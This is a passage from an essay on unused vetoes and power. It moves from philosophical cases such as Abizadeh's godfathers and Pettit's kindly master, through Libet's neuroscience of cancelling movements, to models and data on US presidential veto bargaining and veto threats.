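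Suppose Enzo decided years ago that any henchman who lets the police close in on him will die. Aldo has never thought about it, though if it happened he would fly into a rage and order the henchman killed. Their henchmen are equally afraid, and both gangs kill the officers investigating them. On Abizadeh's account, only Enzo has exercised power. The distinction is subtle, but it seems right, because Enzo made a decision that he could change tomorrow and Aldo has made none.

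Still, Abizadeh may concede too much about Enzo. The assassin is watching the room and will know at three o'clock whether to shoot. Enzo doesn't know the officer exists, and if his men had bungled the killing and kept quiet, he might have learned of it only when the police arrived. He has the conditional intention that invigilation requires, but he isn't keeping watch. This makes him more like a treasurer who has a firm policy on large contracts but no longer opens the envelopes.

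The third objection is that the godfather's power still works through his actions, though only those he would take if his men betrayed him. Abizadeh replies that the godfather would have the same hold over his men even if he could no longer take revenge, provided they believed he could. Likewise, a treasurer would keep the same hold over the board if the members repealed the veto without the board noticing.

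In two further versions nobody is afraid of the godfather. In the first, he is a figurehead, and his henchmen know he can't punish anyone. They serve him because rival gangs would destroy them all if he fell, and because guessing at one man's wishes keeps them coordinated. In the second, he is old and bedridden and has no rivals left, but his henchmen have served him for so long that they can't imagine doing anything else. Friedrich's rule could be stretched to cover the figurehead if we count the expected reactions of rival gangs, but it doesn't apply to the old man at all, because his henchmen's devotion doesn't depend on what they expect anyone to do.

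Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, draws the boundary differently by saying that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. By this definition, the old godfather would have power, in the form of a veto, if he heard of the plan and could still whisper "leave him alone" to men who would obey. His men told him nothing, so he had no real chance to use a veto on this occasion. Abizadeh's charismatic prophet, whose admirers fulfil her wishes before she is aware of having them, would have no power over what they do for her until she noticed. Gilabert distinguishes agents' power from effects such as a body displacing water when it falls into a pond by accident, and the prophet's effect on people through her scent and bearing does look closer to that.

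Gilabert's definition is better for deciding whether someone could have acted, and Abizadeh's is better for finding out whose wishes an organisation serves. A silent veto holder can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. She may be able to block plans that nobody would adjust to suit her, or she may get her way on everything without being able to block anything.

### Passive beneficiaries

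Many theorists would say that the godfather who gives no orders is just lucky. Abizadeh quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who wanted to distinguish people who do well by exercising power from those who are "passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". Keith Dowding calls the second group's advantage "systematic luck", because it comes reliably from their place in society but is not their doing.

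Abizadeh agrees that some people merely benefit. If your neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, you have exercised no power and elicited nothing. This is true even when the benefit is reliable. Someone who gets clean water from the tap every day would still get it if she came to prefer kombucha. The godfather is different because what he gets would change with what he wants. If he came to think that killing policemen was bad for business, his henchmen would sense it and the officer would live.

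This is a good reply on behalf of the godfather, since people find out what he wants and then do it, which is hard to call luck. Abizadeh extends it to a small capitalist who can't leave the country because of his family. The government keeps taxes low for fear of losing hundreds of other small capitalists, who can leave. Later all the capitalists, including him, come to need educated workers and prefer higher taxes that pay for schools, so the government raises taxes. The immobile capitalist gets what he wants both times, although his wishes have no effect. Abizadeh counts this as power because the outcomes vary systematically with the capitalist's preferences.

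They do so only because his preferences vary with everyone else's. If he alone had come to favour higher taxes, say because his daughter had become a teacher, taxes would have stayed low. For him individually, the answer to the welcome test seems to be no. Barry and Dowding's word "luck" fits him fairly well, even if the godfather has something more than luck.

Abizadeh suspects that resentment is out of place towards someone whose power comes only from sharing preferences with others, but he is stricter with people like the godfather. We already blame one another for things nobody chooses, such as wishing others harm or forgetting a friend's important day, and Abizadeh thinks this is fair when the attitude reflects a person's own judgement. A godfather who would be glad to see the officer dead can therefore deserve blame for what his preferences led to. But Abizadeh suggests that the state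 should perhaps not punish him, because he made no choice.

If that is right, a veto holder who has done nothing may still have to answer for plans that others dropped to please her. But she would be answering for what she wanted, and this doesn't show that she exercised her veto or any other form of agency.

### Posts beside a rolling ball

The assassin and the treasurer both stand ready to change an outcome that they leave alone. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, a paper about economics, Philip Pettit (2000) offers a way to say what such readiness explains. Economists explain a great deal of behaviour by self-interest, but people who help a friend or vote are usually not thinking about their own advantage. Pettit suggests that self-interest may still have a "virtual" presence. On his account, people follow habit and custom as long as doing so doesn't harm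 their interests too much. When it threatens to, they notice and begin to consider what they stand to lose.

Pettit compares this to a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. The posts explain why the ball would stay more or less on course if something pushed it, though Newton's laws explain why it has rolled straight so far. He calls the posts standby causes and says they explain the resilience of the ball's path. In the same way, he thinks, economic interests can explain why American slavery was so resilient before the Civil War, even if slaveholders ran their affairs by a more or less religious ideology. Had the ideology begun to fail, their interests would have drawn most of them back.

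A person can also have virtual control. A herder who rides beside his cattle may let them choose their path all day and step in only if one strays. If none strays, he never steers an animal, but the herd's arrival is still no accident. Similarly, the treasurer's attention explains why the cooperative's spending would have stayed sound if the board had become careless, but not why the cooperative bought this boiler.

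But posts have virtual control over a ball without doing anything, so virtual control alone can't make the herder an agent in the cattle's journey. A fence along both sides of the track would have made their arrival just as secure. Unlike a fence, the herder is watching the cattle and intends to turn back any that stray. If he falls asleep in the saddle, he loses virtual control too, unless his horse would turn back strays without him.

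Pettit's alarm bells also help with the treasurer who settled her policy on repairs in her first year and has not reconsidered it. He lists ordinary signals: an unusual situation, a situation like one that went badly for the person before, others in her position doing better, or a drift in her own behaviour. For the treasurer, the signal might be a repair by a contractor who had cheated the cooperative before. Pettit adds that the point at which the bells ring varies from person to person, so for some treasurers they might ring only after the money had gone.

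### The kindly master

Pettit is better known for arguing that a power can harm people even if its holder never uses it. A slave may have a kindly master who lets him live as he likes. On what philosophers call the republican view of freedom, he is still unfree, because freedom means not being subject to someone else's uncontrolled power to interfere. Republicans call this subjection "domination".

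Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject this. As Moen describes the view they share with Hillel Steiner, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents him, and another person's mere power to interfere does not make him unfree. They can still say that slaves are generally unfree, because masters are generally likely to interfere. Goldwater notes that they concede that a slave's unfreedom then becomes a matter of probability and contingent fact. If the master were kind enough, and certain to remain so, the slave would lose little or no freedom by having a master.

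Pettit rejects probability as the explanation. He argues that it would imply a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, since a flattered master is less likely to interfere. It seems wrong to call this liberation, because the slave is still under the master's power and has only found a way to live with it.

Someone on Carter and Kramer's side could answer that having to flatter a master also reduces a slave's freedom. If the master would probably restrict his movements for speaking his mind, the slave is not free to both speak his mind and go where he pleases. He has lost a combination of options, and the master's probable response explains the loss. This answer covers most real slaves well, but it works less well for a slave whose master would tolerate any amount of plain speaking. The two sides disagree about that case, and Pettit describes it more naturally, since the master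 could sell the slave tomorrow and nobody could stop him.

Even if Pettit is right about the slave, it doesn't follow that dominating him is something the master does. Dominating someone is more like having a status than performing an action. If the ability to interfere is enough, the master dominates the slave even while the master is asleep, or away on a voyage and never thinking of the slave. Mill would be an even clearer case, because he could refuse to use his power over his wife but could not give it up without a change in the law. It would be strange to say that he spent his marriage doing to her what he campaigned against.

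Thomas Simpson criticises the republican view by arguing that if the people control the state, as republicans say they must, then they have dominating control over every individual. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit deny that the view defeats itself in this way. But if Simpson were right, it would be hard to name anything the people were doing to each individual they dominated.

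The kind master may still be doing something, depending on what he has considered and what he intends. If he has thought about freeing the slave and decided against it, by Clarke's conditions he may be refraining from freeing him, and he can be asked for his reasons. If he lets the slave run the farm but watches him, intending to step in if the slave ever embarrasses the family, he is an invigilator like the assassin, and the slave's quiet days are partly his doing. A master who has never considered interfering, though he would if provoked, is like Aldo. He dominates the slave just as much as the other masters do, but exercises no agency in doing so.

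The treasurer can block the board's plans, but on the republican view this alone doesn't mean she dominates anyone. The members elect her and can repeal her veto, so they have some control over how she interferes with them. A treasurer whom nobody could remove or overrule would be closer to the kindly master, even if she read every contract and never objected to one.

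## Laboratory subjects who cancel a movement

In the 1980s the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet proposed that people can veto their own movements, much as the treasurer can stop what other people have started. He found that the brain starts preparing for a spontaneous movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it, and he concluded that consciousness doesn't start such movements but can stop them at the last moment. If he is right, unused vetoes are extremely common, because people let most of their urges to move go ahead when they could have blocked them.

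### Half a second before a flick of the wrist

In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke reported that a slow electrical change at the top of the head precedes movements that people make at their own pace. They called it the readiness potential. It can begin a second or more before the movement, and researchers have to average recordings of many movements to see it. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tried to find when during this build-up people become aware of wanting to move.

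The subjects sat in a lounge chair and watched a spot of light circle a screen like the second hand of a clock, once every 2.56 seconds. After the first revolution, they flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Each series had forty flicks, and the usable results came from five students. To check the method, the experimenters also gave the students faint pulses on the back of the hand at random times and asked when they felt each one.

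In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) reports that subjects judged these pulses to have come about 50 milliseconds earlier than they did, so he corrects the time of the urge by the same amount. His averages give the following sequence.

| Time before the muscle becomes active | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1,050 ms | The readiness potential begins, if the subject has roughly planned when to move |
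| About 550 ms | The readiness potential begins, if the movement is spontaneous |
| About 200 ms | The subject becomes aware of wanting to move, by her own report |
| About 150 ms | The same awareness, after the correction |
| Last 50 ms | The motor cortex activates nerve cells in the spine, and it is too late to stop |

On these figures, the brain has been preparing a spontaneous movement for about 400 milliseconds before the person knows she wants to make it. She then has about 100 milliseconds to stop it. But the end of this window may be less sharp than the table suggests. According to *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024), a muscle sometimes starts to respond even on trials where the person succeeds in stopping.

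People can also use the window only if they notice the urge. Three of the five students in the 1983 experiment said that some of their movements, usually a small number, surprised them because they had felt no wish to move beforehand. They had no chance to veto these movements consciously, so it would be odd to say that the students allowed them.

There are two kinds of evidence that people can use the window to cancel a movement. Some of Libet's subjects said that they had felt an urge, suppressed it and then waited for another. Libet had no brain recordings of these vetoes, because the computer saved the preceding activity only when a signal from the muscle triggered it. In a separate test, subjects prepared to move at a pre-arranged time and then cancelled the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds before it was due. A large readiness potential came before the veto, and Libet took this as a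 sign that they had been preparing to act.

Libet also thought it unlikely that a movement needs a conscious go-ahead, because people complete habitual movements without any conscious wish to make them. So when a subject flicks her wrist, her conscious will may contribute nothing except not stopping it. Yet he describes the conscious will as selecting which of the urges "bubbling up" in the brain may go forward. Selecting requires considering the alternatives to some degree, and the experiments timed the urge but did not establish whether the subjects considered stopping.

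Libet thought his account suited traditional ethics because most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do. However, *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) points out that doing the right thing sometimes requires action, not just suppressing an urge.

### Did the subjects intend to move?

Alfred Mele objects that the subjects in the test with the pre-arranged time never intended to move, because they knew from the start that they were going to cancel. At most they intended to get ready. Similarly, a sprinter whose coach has told her to stay in the blocks when the gun goes off may crouch and tense her legs, but she doesn't change her mind when she stays there.

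If Mele is right, a large readiness potential can build up in someone who has no intention of moving. This would weaken both the evidence for the veto and the 1983 paper's conclusion that the brain "decides" to start a movement, or at least to prepare one, before the person is aware of it. Only the weaker claim, about preparing a movement, would still hold.

Libet and colleagues had considered a related difficulty. Brain activity might fluctuate at random and produce a movement when it crosses a threshold. The real decision might then come at the crossing, at about the same time as the conscious wish. They replied that something must still start the drift towards the threshold, so the brain would still be initiating the movement unconsciously. But a drift that could have died away isn't yet a decision.

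A defender of the veto could answer Mele that blocking a movement doesn't require having intended it, just as the treasurer doesn't intend the purchases she could block. A veto only requires a process under way that would lead to the movement unless something stopped it. This answer works well for the subjects who felt an urge and suppressed it, but less well for the pre-arranged test, because people who planned all along to stay still may not have started anything that would have ended in a movement.

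In *To do or not to do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) left more of the choice to their subjects. People in a brain scanner watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked, but on some trials of their choosing they cancelled the press at the last possible moment. Either way, they reported when they had felt the intention to press. An area of the fronto-median cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, was more active when they cancelled a prepared movement than when they completed one. Regions involved in preparing movements were more active in both cases than in a control condition in which the subjects neither prepared nor made a movement. This suggests that the subjects had started to prepare the movements they cancelled.

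Nobody told these subjects which trials to cancel, but they knew they had to cancel sometimes, and they could have decided to cancel before a trial began. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) also raise this concern in *There Is No Free Won't*, because a person who decides early not to act won't prepare an action and so has nothing to inhibit. The brain activity makes an early decision less likely, but Mele could repeat that preparing to move is not the same as intending to move.

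Experimenters cannot easily settle the matter by watching the subjects. *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action* explains that an action someone intentionally cancels has no external signal before it and no behaviour after it. The experimenter has to rely on the subject's report.

It also isn't clear that a single brain area is responsible for such vetoes. In later experiments, subjects chose whether to act on a strong tendency to respond, or whether to put up with pain. According to the 2017 review *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, these experiments linked intentional inhibition to a wider network, including parietal and lateral prefrontal areas on both sides of the brain. Researchers did not understand well how choosing to inhibit a response relates to stopping on a signal, so Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014) studied both in the same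 people (*Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*).

### Racing a computer to the button

One way to make sure subjects intend to move is to reward them for moving. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, had people play a game against a computer. As the review *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, a green light came on, and after about two seconds the players could press a floor button with one foot whenever they wanted. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light signalled them to stop. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers then trained the computer on recordings of each player's brain activity, so that it could detect the readiness potential as it built up and turn on the red light when the player was about to move.

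Players could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, provided the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement. If it came on later, they could not avoid moving. So the readiness potential can start without committing anyone to moving, as Libet's proposal requires. *Probing for Intentions* (2019) reports that an earlier study by Matsuhashi and Hallett, which interrupted people with a probe, put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the movement.

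The 200-millisecond limit may still leave time for a conscious veto, even though Libet's subjects became aware of the urge only 150 to 200 milliseconds before moving. The players needed part of the 200 milliseconds to see the red light and react to it, whereas someone who changes her own mind doesn't have to wait for a light. She might therefore be able to cancel her own movement later than she could obey a signal to stop, but we can't tell from the game whether she can.

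*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether that point has passed. A machine that acted as soon as it detected a person's preparation to move would be faster than her hand, but it would take away her last chance to reconsider. The paper therefore advises against using such a machine to trigger any critical action.

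The game avoids Mele's objection, because players who wanted points had good reason to intend to press and couldn't know in advance when they would have to stop. But the decision to stop was not fully their own. They were obeying a red light, just as a treasurer would be obeying the members' meeting if it instructed her to object to the boiler. When subjects choose for themselves to cancel, it is less certain that they ever intended to move. Libet's subjects who suppressed a spontaneous urge may have had both a real urge and their own reason to stop, but he had no recordings for those vetoes.

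### Does a veto need its own cause?

A second objection to Libet draws on his own earlier work, which suggested that the brain needs about half a second of activity to make a person aware of anything. If so, a veto decision that becomes conscious 100 milliseconds before a movement must have begun about 600 milliseconds before it, earlier than the readiness potential. The veto would then start unconsciously, just as the urge does.

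Libet replies that the veto may not need any unconscious preparation, because controlling a movement is different from becoming aware of a wish to make it. He adds that even if awareness of a decision needs preparation, the content of the decision need not, since unconscious processes might provide the considerations for and against a veto without determining what the person decides. In 1999 he could say that no experiment counted against this. But it is hard to see how the brain could spend half a second producing someone's awareness of a decision if what she would decide remained open throughout that time.

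Filevich and colleagues looked for unconscious activity that precedes a decision to hold back. Participants saw a coloured circle that meant they should press a key as quickly as possible, press it after the shortest possible delay, choose between these two, or not press it at all. Fourteen people each completed 560 trials, and the researchers analysed the brain recordings of thirteen. A delayed response still ended in a key press, so the researchers could use reaction times to identify the trials that involved a delay. To keep participants prepared to press, they gave the instruction to press quickly most often, and they paid a participant 3 pence each time she beat her average from the previous block on those trials.

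When participants could choose freely, the electrical build-up before the circle appeared was stronger on trials where they went on to press quickly than on trials where they delayed. There was no such difference on the instructed trials. This contrast between free and instructed trials was statistically significant from 150 to 100 milliseconds before the circle appeared (p = 0.041) and from 100 to 50 milliseconds before (p = 0.016), but not in the last 50 milliseconds (p = 0.110). The researchers did not correct these figures for multiple tests. They conclude that people's decisions to hold back depend partly on background fluctuations in the brain, and that "free won't may be no more free than free will".

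The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The experiment had only thirteen participants, and they briefly delayed a movement rather than cancelling it. The researchers also divided each participant's free choices at the median reaction time, so half counted as delayed whatever the participant had chosen. Some of the slower presses may have been lapses of attention. The researchers reply that the slower presses took about 600 milliseconds longer than the fast ones, which is too much for an ordinary lapse, and that low alertness should have produced the same pattern on the instructed trials. These replies are reasonable, but the experiment shows only that earlier activity influences choices between options the participants had little reason to prefer, not that it determines those choices. The researchers expect earlier activity to matter much less when someone has a strong motive.

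Even if a better experiment showed that every veto has a cause, like everything else people do, they would still have the power to cancel a movement. Max Velmans argued that a veto that begins unconsciously could still be the person's own free choice. Libet found this unacceptable. We don't hold people responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure, he argued, and he saw no more reason to hold them responsible for a choice whose beginnings they couldn't consciously control. But a seizure doesn't respond to reasons, whereas a person can suppress an urge to shout an obscenity at her professor because she knows what would follow. When the treasurer objects to a contract because the price is outrageous, her objection has a cause but is no less hers. *Predict or classify* (2016) keeps Libet's word "veto" but attributes the veto to particular brain networks.

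### Putting up with an itch

Whether people experience not acting as their own doing is a separate question. Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world the "sense of agency". Someone who flips a switch and sees the room brighten usually feels that she turned on the light. According to *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026), research has mostly measured this feeling for visible movements and their effects. The findings may not carry over to someone who keeps a room bright by leaving the switch alone, because part of the feeling may come from moving one's hand.

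Filevich and Haggard (2012), in *Grin and bear it!*, studied deliberate inaction whose effect people could feel. Electrical stimulation made participants' wrists itch, and they could stop the itch by pulling their hand away. On some trials the experimenters told them whether to pull away or bear the itch, and on others the participants decided. The brain's electrical response to the itch was larger when participants chose to bear it than when they were told to.

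In both cases the hand stayed still and the itch continued, but the brain response differed depending on who had made the decision. This supports distinguishing a person who decides to keep still from one who is merely still. However, a larger brain response to an itch does not show that the participants felt in control. They might have said that the experimenters were entirely responsible for the itch.

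Libet's subjects' reports of suppressing an urge are the clearest sign that people experience restraint as their own. But these subjects felt an urge, and resisting it may have taken some effort. *The Compass of Commitment* (2025) extends this idea to people who struggle to keep a commitment, and argues that the struggle involves forming plans to move and then inhibiting them. That could describe someone's first weeks after giving up smoking, but not Clarke's twentieth year without a cigarette.

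### From seconds to years

These experiments mostly study choices that don't matter to the person making them. According to *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay* (2019), researchers design such tasks so that the subject has no reason to lift a finger now rather than later, or to press the left button rather than the right. She can't really deliberate, and at some point she just becomes aware of an intention to act. Choices that people have reasons for may work differently in the brain. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites some recent experiments suggesting that the readiness potential found before arbitrary choices does not appear before more deliberate ones.

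The lack of consequences may also affect who holds back. In *Choosing not to act* (2014), people who described themselves as more impulsive chose to withhold a response more often, although impulsive people tend to be worse at stopping when a signal tells them to. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it may not hold up. If it does, cancelling many movements in the laboratory doesn't show that a person has much self-control outside it.

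The closest thing to an unused veto in these experiments is a trial in which the subject is free to cancel a key press but completes it. Researchers use these trials mainly for comparison. In Brass and Haggard's experiment, the fronto-median area was less active on them than on cancelled trials, which fits the earlier conclusion that the treasurer does not use her veto when she lets a contract through. But the comparison can't show whether a subject considered cancelling and decided against it or simply pressed the key.

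Reaction times may show a trace of that decision. Filevich and colleagues' participants took about 90 milliseconds longer on average when they chose freely than when they followed an instruction, and the slowing did not differ significantly between quick and delayed presses. A participant who freely chose to press quickly may therefore have briefly considered delaying. She may also have been a little less motivated to be fast, since the researchers paid for speed only on the trials where they had told her to be quick.

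The trials in these experiments are too short to test a policy that someone adopted years ago. The treasurer also differs from Libet's subjects because the plans she could block come from the board, so she may have no urge of her own to resist when she lets them proceed. Experimenters remind subjects of their options every few seconds with a clock, a light or a coloured circle, while the treasurer may not think about her veto for months unless she opens the envelopes.

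## A president whose veto shapes laws he never rejects

Legislators can change a bill because they expect the president to veto it otherwise, which leaves him nothing to reject. This differs from an urge to move a finger, which stays the same whether or not the person might cancel it. Political scientists have closely studied the veto's influence on legislation in the United States, where it affects many more bills than the president blocks.

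After both chambers of Congress pass a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or veto it by returning it with his objections. He can't veto only part of a bill. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the president neither signs nor returns the bill, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned. In that case the bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto, and Congress can't override it.

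Doing nothing therefore usually lets a bill through, as it does for the treasurer. *Trump allows landmark housing bill to become law without his signature* reports that President Donald Trump received a housing bill on 29 June 2026 and announced on 10 July that he would not sign it, in protest at the Senate's failure to pass an unrelated elections bill. He didn't veto it either, and it became law at midnight. He had plainly considered the bill, so he was not being passive.

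It is less clear that he could have stopped the housing bill. It had passed 358 to 32 in the House and 85 to 5 in the Senate, far more than an override needs. But members sometimes change their votes. In January 2026, House Republicans who had supported two minor bills let Trump's vetoes of them stand, according to AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado*. So he may have refrained from blocking the housing bill, or only from issuing a veto that Congress would have overridden.

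### How few vetoes there are

Presidents issued 2,597 vetoes between 1789 and the start of Trump's second term, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*. CBS News' *Trump vetoes the first 2 bills of this term* reported two more in December 2025. Trump had added no others when Outlook India's *Trump’s ‘Mr Veto’ Strategy* gave the Senate's count after the November 2026 midterm elections, so the total was 2,599 in 237 years. Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents* reports that Congress had overridden 112 vetoes by the end of 2024, and lists seven presidents who never vetoed anything. George W. Bush was the first president since the 1820s to complete a four-year term without a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). In *The Presidential Veto*, the political scientist Charles Cameron puts the veto rate between 1945 and 1992 at about 2 per cent of enactments.

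A veto can matter even when it goes unused, so Bush may have had considerable power over legislation in his first term although he vetoed nothing. Inferring otherwise from the lack of vetoes commits what the political philosopher Peter Morriss calls the exercise fallacy, which treats a power as nothing more than its use, as the Megarians did with builders.

Counts of vetoes are also misleading because most vetoes are trivial. Grover Cleveland issued 304 in his first term, mostly against bills giving veterans' benefits to people who did not qualify for them. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed a bill for the relief of the guardian of a boy called Hunter Hoagland. In the same month he vetoed the Taft–Hartley Act, one of the most important American labour laws of the century, and Congress overrode him. A count gives these two vetoes equal weight. For very important bills passed while the president's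 opponents controlled Congress, Cameron reports a veto rate as high as 20 per cent. But even a count limited to important bills would miss the bills that Congress changed in advance to avoid a veto.

### One offer on a line

A model that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978 shows how a veto can matter without being used. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, apply it to presidents. In the model, every possible policy is a point on a line, and each side prefers policies closer to its own ideal. Congress makes one offer, and if the president refuses it, the existing law stays in force. Each side knows what the other wants, and for now, Congress cannot override a veto.

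If the existing law is at 10 and Congress's ideal is at 0, a president whose ideal is 6 will sign any bill from 2 to 10, because each is at least as close to his ideal as the existing law is. Congress wants the bill closest to 0 that he will sign, so it passes 2. The table also includes a president at 4, who would accept Congress's ideal, and one at 11, who prefers the existing law to anything Congress would want to pass.

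| President's ideal | Bills between 0 and 10 he would sign | Law if he had no veto | Law with the veto | Effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All of them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 to 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | None below 10 | 0 | 10 (no change) | 10 |

None of these presidents casts a veto, because Congress never sends a bill that it knows will fail. Counting vetoes would therefore put the power of all three at zero. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can learn nothing about the extent of veto power from how often vetoes occur. Similarly, someone reading the cooperative's minutes can't tell whether the board trimmed its plans to suit the treasurer.

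The president's veto saved him from a law at 0, which would have been six steps from his ideal of 6. But it left him no better off than before, since the new law at 2 and the old one at 10 are both four steps from that ideal. Congress made the offer, so it kept all of the gain.

Overrides weaken the veto further. If the member of Congress whose vote would decide an override has an ideal of 7, she prefers anything between 4 and 10 to the existing law. Congress can therefore pass a bill at 4 and be sure it will become law, even if the president's ideal is 11. The veto now moves the law by 4 instead of 10. That shift depends on her ideal rather than the president's, since the law would also be 4 if his were 9 or 15.

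### Why any president vetoes anything

Vetoes would never happen in this model. The simplest explanation for why they do happen is that Congress isn't sure what the president will accept. Suppose it thinks his ideal may be 6 or 8. A president at 8 signs only bills between 6 and 10, so he would sign a bill at 6 in either case. A bill at 2 is four steps better for Congress if he is at 6, but if he is at 8 he vetoes it and the law stays at 10, four steps worse than the bill at 6. Congress should therefore propose the bill at 2 if it thinks he is more likely to be at 6, and a veto happens when that guess is wrong.

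The two vetoes of December 2025 look like mistakes of this kind. One bill would have helped to finance a water pipeline in Colorado, and the other would have given the Miccosukee tribe more control over part of the Everglades. Both had passed by voice vote. The White House had not threatened to veto either, and AP reports that the veto messages surprised the sponsors. But the model doesn't fit perfectly, because the vetoes also had the effect, according to AP, of punishing people who had opposed Trump on other issues. If he meant them to, the sponsors could not have avoided a veto by moving the bills slightly closer to the policies he wanted.

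Presidents may also veto a bill to get a better offer later. A president at 5 would rather have a law at 2 than keep the existing law at 10. But if Congress doesn't know that, he might veto the bill so that Congress thinks he is at 8 and offers 6. If it does, he gains two steps compared with signing, and if it drops the subject, he loses two. The gamble is worth taking if he thinks a second offer is more likely than not. Cameron finds that Congress mostly makes second offers on the most consequential bills and generally makes none after a veto of a lesser bill.

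None of this works if Congress already knows where the president stands. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by David Primo that, with full information, a president gains nothing from being able to veto repeatedly. If there is a last round, Congress will make the same offer then as it would if there were only one round. The president therefore has no reason to hold out for the last round, and Congress has no reason to offer more before it.

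Trump seems to have had such a strategy in mind in 2026. He said he would become "Mr Veto" if Democrats won Congress, and that the two sides would then probably make deals. He expected to issue vetoes for "a month or two" first, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’*.

In other cases Congress wants the president to veto a bill. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty call this the blame game. In their model, a Congress controlled by the president's opponents sends him a popular bill that it knows he dislikes. If he signs it, he gets a law he doesn't want, and if he vetoes it, voters see him as extreme. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings between 1956 and 1992 fell after major vetoes when the other party controlled Congress, but not after minor ones or when their own party was in control. Scholars usually cite George H. W. Bush's veto of family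 medical leave as an example. In such cases the president uses his veto in a situation his opponents planned.

### What a threat adds

A president can try to influence a bill by announcing in advance that he will veto it. The economist Steven Matthews showed in 1989 that it can be rational for Congress to listen to such a threat, even though the president loses nothing by making it and has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

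On the same line, suppose Congress thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the president is at 0, a 25 per cent chance that he is at 4, and a 15 per cent chance that he is at 6. A bill at 0 will fail only if he is at 6, so Congress passes it and accepts the 15 per cent risk. Now suppose the president can speak first. If he is at 0, he agrees with Congress and has no reason to threaten a veto. If he does threaten one, Congress can therefore rule out 0, and the chance that he is at 6 rises to 37.5 per cent. Congress finds that risk too high and passes a bill at 2 instead.

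A president at 4 would have signed the bill at 0, but he prefers 2, so he makes the threat too. His bluff works because Congress can't tell him apart from a president at 6. For the same reason, no president can convince Congress of his exact position. If Congress believed such claims, a president at 6 would claim to be at 8 and get a law at 6.

In this model, Congress also takes a president's silence to mean that he will sign. Cameron writes that "silence implies consent", because a dissatisfied president would have threatened a veto.

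### What happened to threatened bills

Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, examined bills that Congress sent to presidents from Truman to the first Bush, between 1945 and 1992. There were 2,284, not counting minor bills and second attempts. The researchers took all 162 that the president vetoed and a random sample of 281 that he signed. They searched presidential papers, congressional records and newspapers for veto threats, and checked whether Congress had changed the bill afterwards in the way the president wanted. At least two people coded each bill independently.

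| | Bills signed | Bills vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, no concession | 0 | 33 |
| Threat, some concessions | 27 | 36 |
| Threat, Congress met every objection | 10 | 0 |
| No threat | 244 | 93 |

Congress made concessions on 73 of the 106 threatened bills. The president vetoed every bill on which it conceded nothing and signed every bill on which it conceded everything. The table greatly overstates how common vetoes were, because it includes every vetoed bill but only a sample of the signed ones. After correcting for this, Cameron and colleagues estimate that about 53 per cent of threatened bills ended with a partial concession and a signature.

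This result counts against a rival theory by Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao, which treats a threat as a public pledge that harms the president if he breaks it. Such a president would not sign a bill that met only some of his demands, but presidents did so 27 times in the sample. Matthews's theory allows for this, since on his account Congress learns from a threat only that its favourite bill may fail. His theory is less able to explain the 33 threats that brought no concession. Some of those bills had enough or nearly enough support to override a veto, and a few look like attempts to get the other side blamed.

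A change that follows a threat might have happened anyway. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* therefore compares provisions that presidents threatened with similar ones they didn't. It covers every veto-threatened bill that passed between 1985 and 2016, and finds that about half of the threatened provisions were dropped, a far greater share than in the comparison group. Presidents may choose to threaten provisions that are already in trouble, so the threats may not account for the whole difference.

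Both studies leave out bills that never passed, though a threat might have its greatest effect by killing a bill early. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* includes such bills. It uses the White House's written statements on pending bills other than spending bills, and separates threats in which the president himself says he will veto the bill from those in which his advisers say they would recommend a veto. The results for Bush were as follows.

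| Who made the threat | Threats | Bill vetoed | Bill signed | Bill never reached the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president | 24 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| His advisers | 94 | 1 | 16 | 77 |

The last column can't show that veto threats killed these bills, because most bills in Congress fail without a president's involvement, and the agency did not check whether parts of these were later added to other bills. The comparison between the two rows is more informative. When a bill reached the president, he nearly always vetoed it if he had said he would, and nearly always signed it if only his advisers had threatened a veto. A president who makes the threat himself is stating something like a conditional intention, while a threat from his advisers leaves him free to decide later.

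Presidents who veto the same number of bills can differ widely in how often they threaten to veto. Bush and Barack Obama each vetoed twelve bills in eight years, but 24 per cent of Bush's statements contained a veto threat, compared with 48 per cent of Obama's.

All this evidence is about threats, and making a threat is an act. The veto's effect when a president says nothing is much harder to measure. Cameron points out that every president has had the veto, so there are none without it to compare them with. He suggests that comparing American states might help.

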